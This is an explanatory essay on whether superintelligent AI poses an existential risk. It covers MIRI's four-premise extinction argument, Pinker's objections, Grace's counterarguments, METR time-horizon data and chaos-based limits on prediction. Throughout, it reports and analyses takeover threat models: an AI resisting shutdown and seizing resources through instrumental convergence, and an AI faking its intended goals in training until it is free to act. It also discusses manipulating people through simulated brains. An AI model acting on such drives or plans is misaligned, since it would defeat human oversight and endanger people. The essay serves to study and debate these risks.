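# Does superintelligent AI pose an existential risk? The limits of prediction, the role of experiment, and whether intelligence brings control

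## What is the extinction claim, and what does it rest on?

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could take control of the world and cause human extinction. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described one route to such machines, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems design ever better successors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the case for extinction risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The case reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited scientists in the field.

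Many well-informed people reject the argument. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) stood by his view in September 2026 that most of the scenarios are "preposterous", though he grants in the letter's subtitle that AI has real dangers. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied that each generation of AI models is more intelligent than the last and that a later one will be more intelligent than people.

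### Superintelligence, existential risk and misalignment

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that some experts use the term for a system that surpasses the brightest individuals, and others for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, uses it for an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military capacity.

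The extinction claim depends heavily on how "superintelligence" is defined. If it means something slightly cleverer than the cleverest person, AI developers may well build one, but it is far from obvious that it could overpower eight billion people. If it means something that outdoes all of humanity at everything, including war, then it could defeat humanity almost by definition, and the open question is whether such a thing can exist.

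An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving with no further say over their future. The extinction claim is narrower, so someone can accept that AI threatens to disempower humanity permanently while doubting that it would kill everyone.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Developers may cause it by choosing a goal that leaves out something people care about, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. They may also choose a good goal but fail to get it into the system, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic difficulty, because developers have no method for putting a particular goal into an AI or for verifying that it is there.

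### The argument in four premises

The fullest short statement of the case is MIRI's *The Problem*, which Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others published in 2025. Soares and Yudkowsky made the same case that year in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument comes down to four premises:

1. AI can come to exceed people greatly in ability.
2. Such an AI may have goals that conflict with human ones.
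3. Its intelligence would let it take control of the world.
4. An AI in control, with such goals, would kill people or permanently disempower them.

For premise 1, MIRI argues that the human level is not a natural stopping place. Evolution had to fit the brain through the birth canal, whereas an engineer can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. For premise 3, MIRI asks the reader to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and it treats this as a minimum. It argues that such a nation would beat the rest of the world through better technology, as a modern army would beat a medieval one.

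Three arguments support premise 4. First, people need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could put that matter and energy to other uses. Second, people could threaten the AI by building a rival to it. Third, even an AI that saw no threat in people might build so much machinery that its waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders clear without ill will.

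MIRI concludes that extinction is "the default outcome" and, without an aggressive policy response, more than 90% likely. For the argument to support that figure, each of its four premises must be very likely, because the probability that all four hold is the product of each one's probability given the ones before it. Four premises at 80% each give about 41%, and reaching 90% this way requires an average above 97%. MIRI in effect answers that the later steps are close to certain once an AI is capable enough, because many paths lead to the same end.

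The claim, like the book's title, is a conditional with no date, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 can accept it as readily as someone who expects it next year. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) thinks sceptics' best arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than believers in imminent superintelligence expect, not that its direction will be different. These arguments offer some comfort about the next few years but less about the conditional claim. The pace of progress does matter to premise 3, since a slow and uneven rise gives people time to respond.

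### Would its goals conflict with ours?

Two theses, both associated with Bostrom, support premise 2. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. MIRI illustrates it with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. Likewise, an AI with nearly any long-term goal will achieve more of it if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites the goal, and if it controls more energy and material, so people who might switch it off are an obstacle.

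Pinker has long objected that this confuses intelligence with ambition. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He expanded the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), where he said that human reasoning comes with a drive to dominate rivals because it evolved through natural selection, which is a competitive process. A machine designed by engineers, he argued, could just as easily be an altruist. The question is still under discussion and heads the list of topics for Pinker's November 2026 appearance on Michael Shermer's podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

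Pinker's objection doesn't answer MIRI's argument, which requires an AI's goals to conflict with human ones but doesn't require the AI to want to dominate. MIRI states that neither malice nor a survival instinct is necessary. Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is nearly the orthogonality thesis, and it removes any reason to expect goodwill along with one reason to expect conquest.

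Pinker has a stronger objection when he asks where the conflicting goals would come from. He argues that engineers test what they build, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would hardly misread a simple instruction. MIRI replies that nobody designs a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, and the network may end up pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food. An AI could also understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else, which Pinker's own distinction between knowing and wanting allows.

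### Gaps in the argument

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts raises better objections to premise 2. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) first rebuilt the argument in three parts: superhuman AI will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes it aims for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and AI systems with such goals could take control of the future from humans. She then listed where steps seemed to be missing. She says she does not know how to fill these gaps, but she does not claim that nobody can.

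One gap in the argument is how single-minded an AI would be. Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to what economists call a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the best expected score on one fixed scale of outcomes. No physical system fully meets this definition, because the calculation is intractable. Grace describes a range from a thermostat to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Useful systems might fall well short of that extreme. A household robot could reliably tidy the house using a huge stock of reflexes, without ever looking for strange new ways to get houses tidied. Buyers might even prefer such a robot, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

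MIRI replies that long tasks in a surprising world require the persistence and replanning that make an AI dangerous, and that the leading companies are openly trying to build goal-directed systems. MIRI seems right about the direction of commercial pressure. How far that pressure pushes AI towards goal-directedness is an empirical question, as Grace says, and so is how much goal-directedness a catastrophe would require.

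She also asks how close an AI's values must come to human ones. People differ, so human values cover a range, and an AI's values could be slightly off target and still be no worse than a stranger's. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs almost never does, and she suggests that an AI might learn values just as accurately. She acknowledges that training might instead produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act on others, which could be anything. MIRI expects something close to this. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is therefore about whether training produces systems that pretend.

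The argument also leaves open how far ahead an AI's goals would extend. A player in a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources to play better later. People plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so developers may have little incentive to build AI that cares about the distant future, though such goals could also arise by accident.

On premise 3, Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean because of knowledge and institutions that millions of others built. This point is weaker against AI than it looks, since Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing that shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But they would also depend on people for legal rights, money and positions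 of trust, which people could withhold.

### The main positions

- Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.
- Alexander thinks the risk substantial but uncertain, between one in five and one in three according to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*
- The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, whose effects will arrive at the pace at which people and institutions adopt it.
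- Pinker doubts the concept of superintelligence itself, since he takes intelligence to be a collection of problem-solving mechanisms and no single quantity.
- The economist Robin Hanson puts the risk below 1%.

Another camp holds what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", the view that superintelligence will give overwhelming power to whichever state or company builds it first. This camp accepts most of the argument and agrees with MIRI about how strong such an AI would be. It disagrees with premise 2 because it expects the owners to keep the AI under control.

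Most people in this debate agree that extinction would be bad, and agree about what AI can do today. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk voiced by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and found that 82% of the pairs were incompatible. The speakers disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and the reasons they gave on air may not be the ones that persuaded them. Still, the finding suggests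 that evidence could in principle shift the debate.

### Which disputes bear on which premise

Premise 3 depends partly on how far ahead any mind can predict the future. If small uncertainties grow quickly, no AI, however intelligent, could plan a takeover far in advance. An AI might still carry one out, because an agent that measures the results of its actions and corrects course can often steer events it cannot foresee. Limits on prediction therefore count against a takeover only to the extent that they also limit control.

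The need for experiment bears on premises 1 and 3. In a 2018 essay, Pinker argues that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. If so, experiments could slow both the growth of an AI's abilities and the invention of whatever it would use to win. MIRI concedes that new technology often requires cycles of testing, and that a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster than ours will not necessarily invent 10,000 times faster. But it expects a superintelligence to reduce the number of tests it needs through careful planning and simulation, as designers of space probes do.

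Some of the four premises are easier to test in advance than others. Progress in AI is direct evidence about premise 1, and experiments with existing models can at least probe premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 are harder to test. MIRI argues that an AI that has no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that does, so good behaviour in the laboratory proves little. If that is correct, reassuring test results cannot refute the extinction claim, and its proponents should explain what would.

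## Can intelligence grow far beyond the human level?

The extinction argument starts from the premise that AI can become far more capable than people. Pinker thinks this misunderstands intelligence. In his September 2026 letter, which Alexander quotes in reply, he objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, smart people, AI and then a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and not others, and that it can know only what it learns from observation and experiment.

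### Intelligence as a collection of mechanisms

Pinker set out this view in 2022, in two exchanges with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. In the first, published as Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition, whether a basketball tactic is smart depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and on the rules of the game. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that AI research would lead to "just better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

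Pinker's definition is sensible, and success does depend on the goal and the environment, but it doesn't follow that each combination of the two needs its own machine. One human brain can learn basketball, chess and tax law, none of which it evolved for. The definition doesn't rule out a machine that can learn more things than a human brain can, and learn them better.

Pinker also doubted that larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would stop making silly mistakes, because he thought huge training sets only partly made up for lacking a model of the world. Alexander recalls one such mistake, in which GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. GPT-4 could, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations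 of fluid flow. He accuses Pinker of doubting further progress at every stage since 2019.

The record counts against Pinker's forecasts, though he had hedged this one with a "perhaps". He had also said that even a GPT without the blunders would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence, so its progress did not require him to give up his underlying view. He seems to have kept it. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the dispute, gives Pinker's essay of 23 November a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, the contrast he drew in 2022.

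### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and offered a thought experiment instead. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said in the same situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of copies of this AI and of similar versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, all working together, would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Such a system is possible in principle if the mind is a kind of computation, because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Whether anyone can build one is then an engineering question.

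Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. Einstein proposed a world government to end war, and a faster Einstein would have given the same impractical advice sooner. Pinker added that speed does little for scientific discovery, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten symbols longer. Scientists succeed by focusing on promising theories, and they also have to wait for experiments.

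In the comments, Aaronson correctly answered that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for looking in the right places, and that the extra speed would add to it. A machine that did a thousand years of Einstein's best thinking every year would be superhuman at theoretical physics by any ordinary standard. But it might still get stuck where Einstein would have, so the example establishes less than the extinction argument requires.

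The second exchange, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), moved the dispute to what is physically possible. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that being able to define and recognise such powers doesn't make them possible, and that nobody will reach them by scaling up steroids. Aaronson replied that the question then becomes how close evolution brought the human brain to the physical limit of intelligence, and he saw no reason to think it had come anywhere near that limit. He noted that the brain's size was limited by the need to move around, a tight energy budget and the birth canal, which MIRI also mentions, and that natural selection never tuned the brain for algebraic number theory.

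This seems to be the best argument for the premise, and the Superman comparison does not refute it. Heat vision conflicts with what biologists know about bodies, but no known law of nature limits reasoning to the level of the best human reasoner.

### The general factor of cognition

Pinker also faces an objection based on his own work, which defends the existence of *g*, the general factor of human intelligence. People who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do well on tests of memory and spatial reasoning too, and *g* is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. The writer Sarah Constantin, whose question Aaronson passed on, asked why such a factor should stop making sense just above the highest human score.

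Pinker answered that *g* is irrelevant to AI because it summarises differences among people within the narrow human range, and a statistician can extract a similar component from any set of scores that rise and fall together. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work or how to design a supervehicle. He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could recall strings of digits far better than any person. Richard Hanania, who has discussed the subject with Pinker, suggests that the long public quarrel over *g* primed people to imagine a single linear scale of intelligence for all species and machines.

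Alexander replies that the pattern is not unique to humans. He cites research on rats, primates and birds, and suggests that general ability across species may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. In one of the studies he cites, from 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland gathered published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and foraging for hidden food in 62 primate species. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. This is good evidence of a general factor, although it comes from observers' reports rather than a common test. In another, from 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species, including birds, the same two tests of self-control. Species with larger brains did better, but results on self-control alone cannot show that cognitive abilities in general rise together.

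Evidence from AI itself matters more. Alexander observes that across generations of models, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in them. This can largely be explained simply by newer models having more computing power, data and engineering than older ones, which improved many abilities at once, much as expensive cars have both better engines and better speakers.

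The mundane explanation is enough to support the premise about AI's abilities. If the same inputs improve many skills, and companies keep increasing those inputs, the skills can keep improving whether or not a single thing called intelligence underlies them. Car makers improved their products on most measures for a century without any theory of general car quality. But Pinker is right that a correlation within the range observed so far cannot show how far the improvement will continue beyond it.

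### The skills that a takeover would require

To take control of the world, an AI would have to beat people at specific skills such as strategic planning, breaking into computer systems, inventing weapons and persuading people to help it. Even if abilities are correlated, an AI that is better than people at some of them might not be better at all of them. Even a correlation of 0.8 between general ability and a skill leaves 36% of the variation in that skill unexplained.

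Skills also differ in headroom, the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill physically possible. Noughts and crosses has none, since any careful adult already plays it perfectly, while mental arithmetic has an enormous amount. Two abilities can therefore improve together for years until one reaches its limit and the other keeps improving. We can't infer from a general factor how much headroom there is in persuasion or military strategy.

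Current models can score high on general capabilities and still fall short in a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

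But a takeover might not require general superiority. An AI that wrote dull poetry and mediocre office reports could still be catastrophic if it far exceeded people at hacking and designing pathogens. Pinker's view allows for such an AI. The real dangers he listed in 2022 were mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data and deliberate deception, and he thought each would need its own remedies. If he is right that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, people who expect a takeover have to make their case skill by skill, which makes it harder to prove but not false.

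### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve on which a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task far sooner.

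*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Forecasters have found this pace hard to judge. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, she thought her guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because so few of the tasks were hard enough to test the model that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure was close to her January guess, though METR had changed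 the tasks by then.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

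Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For this reason, some of the early growth in time horizons probably required little improvement in ability.

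A more serious limitation is that METR mainly uses tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that performance drops substantially when assessors judge the work as a whole. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

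Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations based on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

This unevenness gives Pinker's view some support. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so works best where a computer can check them. The method improved particular skills, as Pinker would expect. Judgement may improve more slowly because there is no comparable method for training it, but that doesn't show that machines cannot acquire it.

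Time horizons also cannot measure how far AI might go beyond people. They are based on how long tasks take humans, so they cannot be applied to problems that no human can solve.

### Is there an upper limit?

Alexander concedes that progress "will no doubt asymptote eventually", or level off, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so at today's level or just short of the human one. Because nobody knows where progress will level off, nobody can assume that it will be far above the human level either. Aaronson's point about the constraints on the brain is therefore very important to the case.

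Theorists can at least describe the top of the scale. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, picture a continuum of machine intelligence. It runs from artificial general intelligence at the human level, through systems more capable than large human organisations, to an endpoint they call Universal AI. Two of the co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, worked out much of the underlying theory in the 2000s. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to Pinker's definition. But where Pinker concluded that every combination of goal and environment has its own intelligence, they took an average over all of them:

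Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward an agent π is expected to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest score attainable. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, so no computer can run it, and its score is an upper bound that real machines can approach but not reach.

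Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had outlined a normative model of general intelligence, but this is one. It shows that a single scale is at least coherent. He could fairly respond that an average over all computable worlds reveals little about skill in the actual one, and that the ranking of agents depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. The bound is also very loose, because it doesn't show how far below it people are, or how close a machine that someone could afford to build might come. Even AIXI is not omniscient, since it starts out ignorant and learns only from what it observes. Genewein and colleagues stress that a real superintelligence would not be omnipotent either.

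They also estimate how quickly the inputs to AI are growing. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power, or ten billion times more after a decade. But if each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, this exponential growth brings only steady progress. AI that speeds up AI research could make progress much faster, but growth in finite systems usually meets obstacles and levels off in an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know where growth will level off, and they accept that the present approach may reach its limits by the end of this decade.

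## How far ahead could any mind predict?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant. If it could analyse all this, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. If the world is as predictable as Laplace believed, an AI that kept getting more intelligent could plan further ahead, and its plan to take over the world might run for years without a surprise.

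In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no such plan is possible. They wrote it for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, to open an investigation into how chaos limits intelligence. They assume the strongest superintelligence that physics permits, with unlimited computing power and memory, so any limit they find also applies to weaker systems.

### How errors grow

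Chaos is the behaviour of a system in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Laplace's intellect escapes the problem only because its knowledge is perfect. Real instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers off, theories may fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, and outside disturbances get in. Engineers can usually ignore such errors because they stay small. In a chaotic system they grow, on average, according to this law:

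error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

The constant λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The law holds until the error is about as large as the system's ordinary range of variation. From then on, a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. Solving the equation for the time at which the error reaches the largest tolerable size gives the prediction horizon:

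horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Better measurement helps little because of the logarithm. Cutting the initial error to a tenth always adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the measurement already was. If the initial error is a millionth of the tolerated error, a forecaster would have to reduce it to a trillionth to predict twice as far ahead. An AI with better sensors could therefore predict further ahead than people, but each additional 2.3 Lyapunov times would require another tenfold gain in precision.

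### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a flat, frictionless pinball table with three round disks near the top, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. The ball never slows down, and the player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. The rules are simple enough that anyone could draw the ball's path with a ruler and compass.

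Suppose the player is unsure of the ball's position by a tiny distance d. Two possible paths, parallel and d apart, then hit the first disk at slightly different points on its curved edge. On a disk of radius R, the surface at those points differs in direction by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five:

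error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × initial error

An uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10^-10 m, grows to a centimetre after about 11.4 bounces and to 2.4 cm after 12. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the next disk in the centre, a path 2.4 cm away misses it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 4.3 bounces.

| Initial uncertainty | Bounces until it reaches 1 cm (at most) |
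|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 5.7 |
| 10^-10 m (an atom's width) | 11.4 |
| 10^-13 m | 15.7 |
| 10^-17 m | 21.5 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because he takes Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to prevent anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is too low. The principle restricts position and momentum jointly, so it hardly affects heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow an initial uncertainty of roughly 10^-17 m, which would make about 21 bounces predictable, though the jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. The correction barely weakens his argument, since ten million times more precision raises the limit only from 12 bounces to about 21.

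People can still get good at pinball, so a limit on prediction does not necessarily limit the score. Heninger observes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table.

### Weather and hurricanes

The weather is the classic chaotic system. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. They also note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that forecasters have been applying exponentially more computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder, which fits the horizon formula.

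Google DeepMind recently released an AI hurricane model and reported that it predicts storms' paths at least a day further ahead than earlier models could with the same accuracy.

An extra day matters a great deal to people who may have to evacuate. Forecasters could gain it because earlier forecasts were still well short of the limit that chaos sets. The ten-day figure may also fall short of that limit, because the evidence for it comes from the simulations people have built so far, although AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) treats it as a limit on any intelligence. The true limit is probably not much further off. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so even extremely fine measurements would allow forecasts only two or three weeks ahead.

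Some statistics stay predictable beyond the prediction horizon. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. In simple chaotic systems the long-run averages are stable, and a superintelligence might calculate them better than people do. Heninger and Johnson describe two harder cases. In non-stationary chaos the averages themselves change unpredictably, and in multistable chaos the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Even in these cases a few regularities may remain, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies.

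How far ahead anyone can predict a system also depends heavily on how fast errors grow. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years. Chaos that slow would not stop anyone from predicting the mantle's motion over a human lifetime. Earthquakes are hard to forecast for other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring what happens inside a fault.

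### How much headroom does chaos leave?

The investigation's main concept is headroom, the room for improvement above human skill. AI Impacts says noughts and crosses has no headroom. Chess has plenty, and computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997. Planning a pinball's path between the disks has little headroom, because a superintelligence could see only a few bounces further than a person could. An AI might still beat people at pinball, but through faster reactions or better aim rather than foresight.

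AI Impacts applies this to a story people sometimes tell about AI. An AI shut inside a computer makes a remark to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This sets off a chain of events that only the AI could foresee and that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. The group argues that such a plan would run into a chaotic system somewhere along the way and fail. That seems right, but as the group acknowledges, few people's worries depend on the story.

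A sensible plan would have fewer steps and would work whether or not it rained. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one participant objected that there is ample room to surpass humans without being omniscient. A capable system would look for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable events. This is a good reply. Chaos rules out long, fragile plans, but a general who cannot forecast next month's weather can still bring enough troops to win in any weather.

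The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more broadly that intelligence helps most over short periods, where detailed prediction works, and less over long ones, where people must rely on rules of thumb. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people equipped with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply, so intelligence still helps, and because the Swedish pattern could mean that leaders also need charisma. It accepts that the argument points to a smaller advantage for the AI than one might expect, but not one close to zero.

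### Chaos in the brain

An AI that wanted to take over would have to deal with people, so it matters whether people are chaotic too. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. When they are chaotic, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second, according to AI Impacts. It is much less clear whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. Its electrical activity looks unpredictable, but researchers can rarely distinguish chaos from noise in the recordings, except in unusual states such as an epileptic seizure.

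AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second, at least in its chaotic activity. This confuses the Lyapunov time with the horizon. If the Lyapunov time were one second, a copy accurate to one part in a million would stay close to the original for about 14 seconds. But the extra seconds would hardly help an AI predict what someone will decide next week.

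If this is right, people may be hard to simulate and therefore harder to manipulate. An AI with a faithful simulation of someone could test thousands of messages on it and send the one that worked best. Without such a simulation, it would have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave. AI Impacts suggests that such knowledge might predict behaviour better than a detailed model of the brain would, just as climate averages are a better guide to conditions more than ten days ahead than a weather simulation is.

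People predict one another all day long, however, and the group admits that its argument can seem to rule this out. The parts of the brain behind a particular action may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have stable averages. People can also imagine themselves in someone else's place, using a brain built much like the one they are trying to predict. And a choice may be predictable even when the exact timing of a neuron's firing is not. For example, almost anyone offered either $10 or $1,000 will take the $1,000.

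The evidence that chaos limits prediction is much stronger for pinballs than for people. The pinball result is a proof about an idealised table, and researchers can also prove chaos in many fluid flows. Heninger and Johnson think it likely, but have not proved, that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. They think it only plausible that some human abilities depend on chaos amplifying atomic-scale uncertainty, and they describe the underlying questions as at least partly unsolved.

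That last possibility bears on Aaronson's argument that a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Such a simulation works only if the finer events inside each neuron average out. If proteins amplify the random motion of atoms, and neurons amplify the differences between proteins, then any simulation detailed enough to be accurate would require too much computation to be practical. The estimates of required computing power that AI Impacts collected range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second, largely because researchers disagree about how much detail matters.

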